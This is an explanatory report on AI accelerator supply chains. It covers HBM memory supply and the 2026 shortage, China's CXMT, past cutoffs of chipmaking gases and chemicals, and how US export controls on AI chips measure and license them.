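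Epoch AI estimated demand by adding the growth in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories to the number of accelerators each designer sold. It converted the totals into wafers and memory using each chip's size, yield and memory capacity. Since many of these figures are uncertain, it gave each one a range, drew random values from the ranges many times, and took the median result.

| Input | World supply for 2025's chips | Share used by the four designers |
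|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge processor wafers | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | About 12% |
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000–625,000 wafers | Over 90% |
| HBM | $31.6 billion | Over 90% |

These figures imply that the four designers used about 400,000 processor wafers and more than 500,000 packaging wafers. The packaging count is higher because a finished package covers more area than the processor dies inside it. Epoch AI names packaging and HBM as the main limits in 2025 based on these shares.

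The evidence for a supply limit is stronger for packaging than for memory. Epoch AI compared AI designers' use of packaging with capacity, so a share above 90% means that the production lines were nearly full. For HBM, it measured supply by the size of the market in dollars, which doesn't show whether factories could have made more. AI designers would also buy more than 90% of HBM even in a glut, because hardly anyone else buys it. The case for a memory limit depends more on manufacturers' reports. SK Hynix, for example, has sold its entire 2026 output and stopped taking new orders for its main memory products, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*.

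Processor wafers have also become scarcer since 2025. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once capacity reaches its target, but it is now building extra 3 nm fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. In October it added another in Tainan, Taiwan, which is due to start production in the first half of 2028. It is also converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm. AI chip designers now compete for these wafers with each other and with makers of the general-purpose processors that AI data centers also need, so outbidding phone makers helps them less than it used to.

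Before deciding how many chips to make, TSMC checks the progress of data centers under construction, so that its chips will not sit in storage. It does this because, according to Wei, each customer gives him an honest forecast but the forecasts add up to more than the real demand.

### How HBM works, and who makes it

HBM is made by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary type of computer memory. A stack usually has eight or 12 of these dies on top of a base die that handles communication with the processor. The manufacturer etches thousands of vertical holes through each DRAM die and fills them with copper. It then grinds the dies thinner than a human hair and bonds them together. Thin dies bend and crack easily, heat builds up in the middle of the stack, and one bad joint can ruin the whole stack.

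Accelerators need this memory because reading data often takes much longer than calculating with it. An accelerator has to read a language model's parameters from memory for each token (a word or part of a word) the model produces. Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters of one byte each. Nvidia's Blackwell can read roughly 8 terabytes and perform roughly 4 quadrillion operations a second. At those speeds, reading the parameters takes 12.5 milliseconds and the arithmetic, at two operations per parameter, takes 0.05 milliseconds. With a single user, the processor would sit idle more than 99% of the time.

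Operators reduce this waste by serving many users at once, so that one pass through the parameters produces a token for each of them. But each user's conversation also takes up memory, and long conversations fill it, so designers keep adding HBM. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) forecasts that custom AI chips will go from 96 or 192 gigabytes each to 216 or 288 during 2026, and that Nvidia's Rubin Ultra will have 384 gigabytes per processor in 2027.

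HBM takes a lot of manufacturing capacity for the amount of data it holds. TrendForce estimates that by the end of 2026 HBM will use 22% of the three main suppliers' DRAM wafers but provide only 9% of their DRAM bits. On these figures, a wafer of ordinary DRAM yields nearly three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, so moving wafers to HBM reduces the memory supply for phones, PCs and servers by much more than it increases the supply for AI chips.

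SK Hynix had 50% of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). (The shares total 101% because of rounding.) A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Micron is American but makes most of its HBM in Taiwan and Japan. SK Hynix also relies on Taiwan's TSMC to make the base dies for its newest generation of HBM, HBM4.

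Samsung's rapid gain suggests that buyers could replace a lost HBM supplier sooner than they could replace TSMC, if another company already had a suitable product. Getting a product approved can be slow. Samsung spent more than a year trying to get an earlier generation, HBM3E, through Nvidia's tests. Losing SK Hynix would still do great damage. If its rivals took two years to replace half of the world's supply, the formula for lost production gives a loss of 12 months of world HBM output (0.5 × 24), minus buyers' stocks.

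### The 2026 memory shortage

Prices for ordinary DRAM rose first. A common 16-gigabit chip cost $6.84 on the spot market on September 20, 2025, and $27.20 on December 1, according to Tom's Hardware. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM, which larger customers pay, rose 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. By Counterpoint Research's figures, DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was nearly five times that of a year earlier, mostly because of higher prices.

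Data centers caused most of the increase in memory demand, and CSIS expects them to take about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. OpenAI alone reportedly secured agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, about 40% of world output. In June, American carmakers, medical device makers, retailers and other industries asked the Trump administration to act on the shortage.

Price rises slowed in the summer. TrendForce forecast that ordinary DRAM contract prices would rise only 13–18% in the third quarter, because PC and phone makers were reaching the limit of what they could pay (*AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26*, 2026). Several American cloud companies had also signed long-term agreements that capped their prices, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026). Some of these companies were building up stocks of DRAM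 because a shortage of server CPUs had slowed the assembly of complete systems.

By contrast, HBM prices, which suppliers set once a year, were lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*. From the start of 2026, suppliers earned more from a wafer of server DRAM than from a wafer of HBM. They could therefore threaten to move capacity back to ordinary memory, and TrendForce expects HBM contract prices to rise to several times their present level in 2027.

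AI developers will thus pay more for each accelerator, and some accelerators may have less memory than planned. TrendForce reports that Nvidia has considered several smaller or older HBM configurations for Rubin Ultra, partly because it expects DRAM to remain in short supply through 2027. A memory executive told Reuters in late 2025 that the shortage would delay data-center projects (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

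Forecasts of when the memory shortage will end have moved later. In November 2025, SK Hynix expected it to last until late 2027. In July 2026, Samsung said that 2027 would be worse than 2026 and that the shortage would persist through 2028 (Chen 2026, *Samsung*). By October, both companies expected it to last for years despite their rising investment (Wang 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*). In November 2026, the chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese maker of memory modules, predicted that the worst would last until mid-2027 and that supply was unlikely to match demand before late 2028 (Herbst 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*).

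Construction times support these companies' forecasts of a long memory shortage. A memory fab costs $15–20 billion, according to CSIS, and one started today would take at least three years to open and longer to reach full output, according to The Next Web's *The AI boom broke the memory market*. South Korea announced a $576 billion investment drive in June 2026, but new plants started under it will add little supply before 2029. The companies also have a commercial interest in these forecasts, because they all sell memory and talk of a long shortage helps them raise prices and sign long contracts. Samsung is moving 60–70% of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements.

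A fall in AI spending could end the shortage much sooner. Memory makers have been through many cycles of shortage and glut, so when this shortage began, they were cautious about building factories that might later sit idle.

### The American control on HBM

On December 2, 2024, the US Commerce Department began to require a license for exports of HBM to China. The rule applies to memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. Bandwidth density is the rate at which the memory can move data divided by the area it takes up. An HBM3 stack moves 819 gigabytes per second and covers about 120 mm², so its density is nearly 7. A typical graphics-memory chip has a density well below 1. Because the rule is based on the property that makes HBM valuable to AI, a manufacturer cannot get around it by renaming the product or departing from the industry standard.

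The department used the foreign direct product rule to cover Samsung and SK Hynix as well as Micron. An exception with several conditions allows some sales of memory with a density below 3.3, a limit that some older HBM2 meets. In practice, the rule blocks HBM2E and everything newer.

Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's HBM in expectation of export controls, and that Chinese customers had provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that Huawei had collected 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C accelerators.

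The rule also doesn't cover HBM already packaged with a processor, if the product's main function is processing. Separate rules cover such products, based mostly on how powerful the processor is. Nvidia weakened its H20 to comply with those rules, but each one shipped to China contained 96 gigabytes of HBM3.

*China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) describes how smugglers get memory into China. Companies in third countries ship partly assembled modules there, and others recover the memory and attach it to Chinese processors. Some Chinese companies instead buy through foreign offices or partners. The memory shortage probably makes both routes harder, because Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron can sell all their output elsewhere and have little reason to risk violating export controls.

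The control delayed Chinese accelerator makers, but it also gave them a strong reason to develop a domestic supplier. The December 2024 measures added about 140 entities to the US export blacklist, but not CXMT, the company most likely to become that supplier.

### CXMT and the limit on Chinese accelerators

CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) began in 2016 as a project of the entrepreneur Zhu Yiming and the city government of Hefei, which paid for about 80% of its first phase. It licensed patents from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and hired engineers who had worked at Qimonda and at companies in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to it. CXMT lost money for nearly a decade, and Wang and colleagues think it could not have survived without patient state investors.

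It is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. Counterpoint Research puts its share at 10% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4% a year earlier. The shortage has made it very profitable, although its newest ordinary memory costs over 30% more per bit to make than its rivals'.

CXMT has found HBM much harder to make. Wang and colleagues estimate that only 35% of its dies for an eight-layer HBM3 stack work and that 70% of finished stacks work, for an overall yield of about 25%. They regard stacking as the main obstacle and expect lower yields for 12 layers. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3 in 2022, so CXMT is at least four years behind. It may skip HBM3 to concentrate on HBM3E. CXMT could run its next DRAM process without EUV machines, as Micron has done with a comparable one, but good yields would be harder to achieve.

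CXMT also has a financial incentive to make ordinary DRAM instead of HBM, because ordinary DRAM brings higher margins and yields more than three times as many bits per wafer. The prospectus for its planned stock listing does not mention HBM. At the end of 2025, CXMT used about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM. Wang and colleagues expect government pressure to raise this to 30,000 a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028, when CXMT would have 12% of the world's HBM wafer capacity.

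These figures allow a rough estimate of how many Chinese AI accelerators CXMT could supply with HBM. If a wafer holds 500 HBM dies and 35% of them work, the 175 good dies make about 22 eight-layer stacks, of which 15 work. An Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so each wafer supplies just under two accelerators. At that rate, 5,000 wafers a month would supply about 115,000 accelerators a year, and 30,000 wafers a month about 690,000. If CXMT doubled its yield, it could supply twice as many without adding production capacity.

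Chinese accelerator makers therefore still depend on their stockpiles and on smuggled memory. Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, are likely to adopt CXMT's memory, but Wang and colleagues believe Chinese designers would still choose foreign HBM if they could get it. Huawei and CXMT are developing custom memory outside the industry standard, which could offset some of the difference in speed. Until CXMT's yields improve, memory could limit the number of Chinese accelerators even if SMIC produced many more processors.

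## Gases and chemicals: what happened when supplies were cut

Chip plants also depend on gases and chemicals that cost little and come from a handful of producers. Since 2019, government action or war has cut off a large share of the supply of one of these inputs three times: Japanese chemicals for South Korea in 2019, Ukrainian neon in 2022 and Qatari helium in 2026. The large chipmakers kept producing each time despite warnings that factories would stop, although the helium supply had still not recovered in early December 2026. Some of the materials in chip substrates would be much harder to replace.

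### Japanese chemicals, 2019

On July 1, 2019, Japan announced that exporters would need a separate license for each shipment of three materials to South Korea, instead of a general license that lasted for years. A decision on each application could take 90 days. The first material, hydrogen fluoride, is used to clean wafers and etch silicon oxide. The second, photoresist, is the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, and the controls mainly covered the type for EUV machines. The third, fluorinated polyimide, is a clear film for folding screens and matters little for chips.

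The Japanese government said South Korea's export controls were too lax. The South Korean government saw the move as retaliation for court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Korean wartime laborers.

South Korea bought over 90% of its photoresist and 44% of its hydrogen fluoride from Japan. The hydrogen fluoride figure understates its dependence on Japan, because much of the rest came from China in less pure grades. According to press reports, chipmakers had one to three months of supplies in stock. In August, Japanese customs recorded no exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea.

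Samsung and SK Hynix kept their plants running. Korean companies such as Soulbrain expanded their purification of hydrogen fluoride, and by the autumn SK Hynix was using the Korean product in part of its production. South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell by about 86% between 2018 and 2020, so Japanese suppliers permanently lost much of this business. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

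Photoresist is a weaker test of a supply cutoff because Japan approved the first shipment of the EUV type about a month after its export rules began, and Samsung could also buy from a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium. South Korea still bought roughly four-fifths of its photoresist from Japan in 2021, so the effects of a long refusal remain unknown.

The timing also helped, because memory makers had large unsold stocks in 2019. The contract price of ordinary memory kept falling through July, even as the spot price jumped by more than 20%. A stoppage of a few weeks would have cost memory makers much less then than during the 2026 shortage.

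### Ukrainian neon, 2022

The lasers in DUV lithography machines contain a gas mixture that is more than 95% neon. Impurities build up as the laser runs, so operators must keep replacing some of the gas. Air contains about 18 parts per million of neon, which companies collect as a byproduct at large air-separation plants. Many of these plants supply oxygen to steelworks. Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified crude neon that came largely from Russian steelworks.

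Ukraine's two main neon suppliers, Ingas and Cryoin, stopped production after Russia's invasion in February 2022. Reuters calculated that they had supplied 45–54% of the world's chip-grade neon. Cryoin said prices had already risen by up to 500% since December. Estimates of how long chipmakers' neon stocks would last ranged from a few weeks to three months or more.

An earlier crisis had prepared the industry. After neon prices rose about 600% around the time Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, laser makers found ways to cut neon use by up to half on some machines, and chipmakers found other suppliers. By 2021, South Korea was getting about two-thirds of its neon imports from China and 23% from Ukraine.

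Chinese producers raised neon output in 2022. The steelmaker POSCO had just begun to make neon in South Korea, and by October SK Hynix was getting 40% of its supply domestically. EMSNow's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock* credits the 2022 shortage with pushing South Korea toward domestic production. No major chipmaker reported a shutdown for lack of neon, and prices fell in 2023. Weak demand for phones and PCs from mid-2022 probably made the adjustment easier.

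### Qatari helium, 2026

Chip plants use helium mostly to keep wafers at a steady temperature. Plasma etching heats the wafer in a near-vacuum, where little gas is available to carry heat to the cooled plate beneath it, so the machine blows helium into the gap. Helium conducts heat about six times as well as nitrogen and does not react with anything in the chamber. Hydrogen conducts heat even better, but it is flammable and reactive. Neon is inert but conducts less well, and Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) quotes a physicist who expects neon to cost far more. Chip plants also use helium to carry reactive chemicals during film deposition, flush out residue after cleaning, and find leaks in vacuum chambers, according to Tom's Hardware and Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry* (2026).

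Producers separate helium from natural gas. Qatar made about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic meters of helium in 2025, all at Ras Laffan, its center for liquefied natural gas. On March 2, 2026, Iranian drone attacks led Qatar to halt production there. *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (Chan, 2026) reported that more strikes on March 18 and 19 caused damage that cut Qatar's annual helium exports by 14%. That damage alone would have removed only about 5% of world output. Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz reduced supply far more because it also blocked exports from the undamaged plants.

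The closure also trapped about 200 liquid helium containers, which cost about $1 million each. A container keeps helium cold for 35 to 48 days, after which the helium warms up and escapes through relief valves. Even with helium available elsewhere, suppliers had to find containers and reorganize their routes.

South Korea got 64.7% of its helium from Qatar in 2025. Taiwan's exposure is less clear. TrendForce's *Under Qatar's Shadow* (2026) repeats an estimate of about 30%, but Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, found that Qatar supplied nearly 88% of Taiwan's rare-gas imports, up from 46% four years earlier. The lower figure is suspiciously close to Qatar's share of Taiwan's natural gas, and a *New York Times* article published in Oman Observer also reports that Taiwan gets most of its helium from Qatar. Taiwan was probably at least as exposed as South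 Korea.

Estimates of helium stocks also differ. TrendForce puts them at over two months for TSMC and about six months for the South Korean memory makers. Richard Brook, a former gas executive, said chipmakers could keep only about six weeks' supply of liquid helium in containers before it began to warm. Companies can store helium as a gas for much longer in underground salt caverns, and the larger estimates may include helium that gas suppliers had set aside or were already shipping.

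### The forecasts and the outcome

Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, gave the most quoted warnings. On March 4 he said that if the outage lasted more than about two weeks, distributors might have to move equipment and approve new suppliers, which could take months. Later in March he compared the shortage to a tsunami still far out at sea. The National's *Iran war puts endangered helium supplies at risk as Qatar halts exports* (2026) reported his estimate that other sources could replace only about half of the lost supply. In April, the Qatar Financial Centre's *Helium under pressure* warned that chipmaking worldwide could face meaningful constraints if the disruption lasted through the summer.

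Others expected chipmakers to cope. In *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026), Oxford Economics saw no immediate threat to production. Hutcheson (2026), in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect*, looked at nine earlier disasters in chip supply, one of which removed half the world's capacity for a packaging material. Over the following 12 months, chip sales and the number of chips sold both averaged slightly more than their five-year moving averages.

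Hutcheson's comparison is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. It covers only nine cases, and worldwide totals can hide a shortage of one kind of chip. The moving average is also centered on each month, so it includes sales from after the disaster. A lasting fall in sales would therefore lower the average they are compared with.

By June, chipmakers had fared better than the warnings suggested. TSMC expected no significant impact, and Infineon and STMicroelectronics reported no effect on production, according to Petroni and Orru in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*. TechInsights found no reports of trouble at Intel, UMC, GlobalFoundries or Tower. Intel and Micron already bought most of their helium from American sources.

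There is less evidence for the autumn, but it suggests the same conclusion. In November, a chemist told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant. Polar Semiconductor, a small manufacturer in Minnesota, said that one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries. Most of this evidence comes from companies that want to reassure customers, and it might not reveal a small loss of output. Still, TSMC's chairman said in July that packaging was holding back his customers.

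The helium market did tighten, much as Kornbluth had predicted. He had also said from the start that suppliers would serve chipmakers and hospitals first. Spot prices more than doubled early in the war, though spot sales make up only about 2% of the market. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, raised its helium prices by more than 30% on average from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026).

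Russia then restricted helium exports in April, according to *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026). China imposed a temporary export ban on July 10, according to *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026). In October, *US designates helium as critical amid European supply squeeze* (Euronews, 2026) described Europe as scrambling to secure its share.

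Supply from Qatar has not recovered. In June, a source told Reuters that the undamaged LNG plants could return to full output within a month (gCaptain, *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month*, 2026). Three months later, Qatar suspended some shipments into November and early December (The National, *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply*, 2026). On November 6, Marketplace still put the loss at about 30% of world helium supply.

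Qatar's energy minister, Saad Sherida al-Kaabi, said on December 5 that the two damaged LNG production lines would return between mid and late 2029. *First North Field East LNG train due in first half of '27* (Varghese, 2026) reports that other delivery interruptions will continue for as long as the situation in the strait requires. A new production line should start in the first half of 2027, but its gas must leave through the same strait.

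### Why chipmakers could adapt

| | Hydrogen fluoride, 2019 | Neon, 2022 | Helium, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share lost | 44% of South Korea's imports | About half of world chip-grade supply | About a third of world supply; 65% of South Korea's imports |
| Stocks | 1–3 months | A few weeks to 3 months or more | Over 2 months at TSMC; about 6 months in South Korea |
| Price change | No good public record | Up to 500% | Spot price more than doubled; one supplier's prices up 30% |
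| Substitution time | About 3–6 months | Under a year | About 4 months for the main shift in Asia |
| Effect on chip output | None reported | No major shutdown reported | None reported by large chipmakers |

The helium cut is the best documented case, and it did little harm mainly because chipmakers use only a minority of the gas. Their share is about a quarter of the world's supply, according to Petroni and Orru. Edison Group's *The Iran war may have triggered the next global supply shock* puts world demand at about 170 million cubic meters a year, so chip plants need roughly 43 million. Without Qatar, the world would still produce about 127 million, three times what chip plants need, including 81 million from the United States. Chipmakers could therefore get all they needed if other users went without and suppliers could move the gas to Asia.

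Chipmakers could also easily afford to outbid the other users of helium. TrendForce cites a pre-war price of about $500 per thousand cubic feet and analysts' fears that it might reach $2,000. A year's helium for the whole chip industry would cost about $750 million at the first price and $3 billion at the second. TSMC alone took in about $3.6 billion a week in the third quarter. Brook said chipmakers will "outbid anybody." A Bloomberg analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware expected manufacturers to favor AI chips over less profitable ones if helium ran short, so AI developers would be among the last to suffer.

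Other producers made up part of the loss. By July, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were getting more of their noble gases, including helium, from the United States than from any other country (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Suppliers also drew on gas stored in large caverns. Linde's new cavern in Texas can hold more than 3 billion cubic feet (about 85 million cubic meters), enough to supply the chip industry for about two years if full.

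The formula for lost production shows roughly how much stocks mattered. Suppose South Korea took four and a half months, until mid-July, to replace the 65% it had bought from Qatar. If all the new supply arrived at the end, chipmakers would have been short by 2.9 months of normal use. Six months of stock would have covered that easily, but Brook's six weeks would not. If the new supply built up steadily over the period, the shortfall would have halved to about a month and a half, and six weeks of stock would have been just about enough.

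Helium recycling helped less in 2026 than it might in future. In 2025, Samsung began to capture and purify used helium on some production lines, which saves about 4.7 tons a year. It projects that extending the system to every line would cut its total helium use by 18.6%. That is far below the share of its helium supply that South Korea lost, but it would make stocks last longer.

Buyers that adapted to supply cuts have often come to depend on another country instead. By 2021, South Korea relied mostly on China for neon, and Asian chipmakers now rely on the United States for helium. Wang (2026) raises this concern in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*. One war can also threaten several inputs at once. In March, South Korea reviewed its supply of 14 chipmaking materials and types of equipment because of their ties to the Middle East. South Korea buys 90% of its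 imported bromine from Israel, according to EMSNow. Buyers might have managed less well if they had needed to replace many of these materials at the same time.

### Insulating film and glass cloth

The substrate under a packaged chip contains materials that would be harder to replace than helium. Its core is glass cloth soaked in resin. The manufacturer presses a thin insulating film onto both sides of the core, drills tiny holes with a laser, plates copper wiring and repeats the process. Substrates for large AI accelerators can have around 20 layers.

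Ajinomoto, a Japanese company, makes more than 95% of the film used in high-performance processors. Nittobo, also Japanese, makes most of the special glass cloth, about 90% by common industry estimates. Silicon expands very little when heated. A substrate that expands much more bends and can break the solder joints, and the risk grows with package size. Nittobo's glass expands about half as much as ordinary glass fiber, so designers of large accelerators have few alternatives.

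Both materials are a small part of an accelerator's cost, so buyers would pay far more for them if they had to. AI companies can also outbid phone makers, which use similar glass cloth. *Nikkei Asia* reported in January 2026 that Apple had sent staff to Japan to secure supplies. But paying more won't quickly increase the supply of cloth, because Nittobo has to build furnaces and weaving capacity, and its main expansion is not due until 2027.

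Chipmakers cannot recycle the film or glass cloth either, because both become part of the product. Competing suppliers include Sekisui Chemical for film and Taiwanese and Chinese companies for glass cloth, but customers test a new material for a long time before they trust it. A weak bond or a bubble in a fiber may cause a failure only after many cycles of heating and cooling, by which time the substrate carries an expensive processor and its memory. The cloth stores well, but the film is only partly cured and has to stay cold, so large stocks of it are hard to maintain.

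Suppose Nittobo's plants were destroyed, buyers held three months of stock, and rivals increased output steadily, taking two years to replace its 90% share. The world would lose about eight months of production (0.9 × 24 ÷ 2 − 3) of the chips that need this cloth. The two years and the three months are guesses, but the loss would still be about five months if replacement took 18 months. AI companies would get a larger share of the remaining supply, leaving less for phones and other products.

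Past substrate shortages and disruptions give mixed evidence. In 2021, rising demand and too few factories caused a shortage of finished substrates that limited Intel's shipments of PC processors, even though Intel could pay well and took over some manufacturing steps itself. The March 2011 earthquake in Japan stopped plants in Fukushima that made about half the world's supply of a common substrate resin. They restarted within about two months, and chipmakers relied on their stocks in the meantime. The plants needed repairs and electricity, but nobody had to develop a new resin or approve a new supplier.

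## How US export controls on AI chips work

The US government requires a license to export AI chips for certain combinations of chip, buyer, destination and use. No US law bans their sale to China outright. The government has changed which combinations need a license almost every year since 2022, and Nvidia has repeatedly responded with a chip that falls just below the new limit. In November 2026 the government extended the rules to data centers in other countries that rent American chips to Chinese companies.

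### From the control list to a license

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the licensing system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An exporter first checks the control list, which gives sensitive products a code based on their technical properties. The code is 3A090 for powerful AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them.

Whether a listed chip needs a license depends mainly on the destination and the buyer. The strictest rules apply to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. A license can also be required when a buyer elsewhere has a parent company based in one of these places, or when the exporter knows the chip will be put to certain uses. Knowledge includes awareness that a violation is likely, so an exporter can't escape liability by ignoring warning signs.

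If the exporter needs a license, BIS and other departments judge the application under a published review policy. A presumption of denial means they will refuse unless the exporter gives them a strong reason not to, and a presumption of approval means they will grant the license unless they find a strong reason to refuse. Under case-by-case review, officials have no default answer. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says that under the October 2023 rules, an application to ship Nvidia's H100 to a Saudi subsidiary of Alibaba would probably fail, while one for a Saudi subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud would probably succeed.

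The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions that it considers a threat to American security or foreign policy. In most cases, exporters need a license to send them even ordinary American products. Huawei has been on the list since 2019. In October 2023, BIS added two Chinese designers of AI chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Foundries then needed a license to supply them with chips, according to the bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*.

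The foreign direct product rule gives BIS this power over foundries abroad. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and a chip could travel from there to Malaysia without entering the United States. American rules still apply because TSMC uses American equipment and software. For the same reason, a Chinese company cannot freely order a powerful chip of its own design from TSMC.

BIS can act quickly by sending a company a letter that requires a license for particular products, without publishing a rule. In August 2022 it sent Nvidia such a letter covering sales of the A100 and H100 to China, six weeks before the first general rule on AI chips.

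### How the rules measure a chip

BIS scores a chip by its total processing performance (TPP) and, since October 2023, by its performance density:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

performance density = TPP / die area in square millimeters

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Many AI chips perform twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying by the bit length gives both formats the same score. If the scores differ, the highest one counts. The die area includes the full area of every processor die made with modern transistors (roughly 16 nm and below) but excludes the memory stacks.

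The A100, for example, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its die measures 826 mm², which gives a performance density of 6.0. Nvidia's specifications give these results for its main chips:

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Die area | Performance density | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 826 mm² | 6.0 | 2.0 TB/s |
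| H100 | 989 trillion | 15,824 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | 3.4 TB/s |
| H20 | 148 trillion | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 | 4.0 TB/s |
| H200 | 989 trillion | 15,824 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | 4.8 TB/s |

The last three chips share a processor design. The H200 has faster and larger memory than the H100. Nvidia disables or slows much of the H20's processor, which lowers its TPP without shrinking the die.

### The first limits and the chips built to fit them

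The rule of October 7, 2022, required a license to export a chip to China if its total processing performance (TPP) reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition singled out chips suited to large clusters, because training a large model requires thousands of processors to exchange data constantly. The A100 was slightly over the first limit and exactly at the second.

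The US government imposed the controls because of military concerns. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) argues that AI models trained on the restricted chips could help China design weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems.

Nvidia responded by slowing the connections between chips. The A800 was an A100 with links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, and the H800 was an H100 with links slowed to the same speed. Both kept their full processing speed and were legal to sell to China without a license. CSET reports that BIS came to believe these chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability."

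In October 2023 BIS therefore dropped the condition on link speed and set new limits for data-center chips:

| Requirement for China | TPP of at least | Performance density of at least |
|---|---|---|
| Full license | 4,800 | No minimum |
| Full license | 1,600 | 5.92 |
| Notice 25 days before export | 2,400 | 1.6 |
| Notice 25 days before export | 1,600 | 3.2 |

According to Export Compliance Daily, officials said the density threshold would cover the A800 and H800. It does, but dropping the link-speed condition would have been enough to cover them, because both chips have a TPP above 4,800. Density matters more for smaller chips. A new 300 mm² chip with a TPP of 2,000 has a density of 6.7 and needs a license, because a buyer could use several of them in place of one large chip. An old 800 mm² chip with the same TPP has a density of 2.5 and doesn't need one.

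Nvidia then designed the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is below the 2,400 limit and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 limit, so exporters did not have to give notice. But the rules did not limit memory bandwidth, and the H20 reads its memory faster than an H100. Generating text often depends on memory speed, so the H20 was good for running large models, though poor for training them.

The 2023 rule also extended the licensing requirement for advanced chips to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, and to companies anywhere in the world whose parent company is in an embargoed country. BIS feared that Chinese companies would otherwise train their models in data centers they built abroad.

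Companies complained that the October 2022 rule was too complex and took effect too quickly. BIS simplified some of the wording but rejected a long delay, saying that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking tools and supercomputer parts. The surge in ASML's sales to China in 2023 supports this argument.

### A worldwide system that never took effect

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to send the most advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for lower-risk sales. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes the rule's aim as preserving American leadership while keeping large clusters and the best models from hostile users.

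The rule divided the world into three groups (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). Eighteen close partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could import chips fairly freely. License applications for embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial. Most other countries could each import chips with a combined TPP of up to 790 million through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. They could double this limit by giving the United States security assurances. A small buyer could also get about 1,700 H100s a year without a license.

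American cloud companies could apply for a general authorization to build data centers in most of the world. In return, they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power at home and put no more than 7% in any one country outside the partner group. The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations and the developer had not made the weights public.

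In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Those countries and the chip industry had also objected to the rule.

But BIS left the text in the regulations for another 18 months, so exporters had to work out which parts still mattered. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that even the announcement counted as a rule, which the administration should have submitted to Congress. The GAO couldn't force BIS to enforce anything (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*), but its decision added to the confusion.

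### From the H20 ban to H200 sales

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it now needed a license to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered chips that matched the H20's memory or link bandwidth, which closed the gap in the 2023 limits. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and materials it could no longer use.

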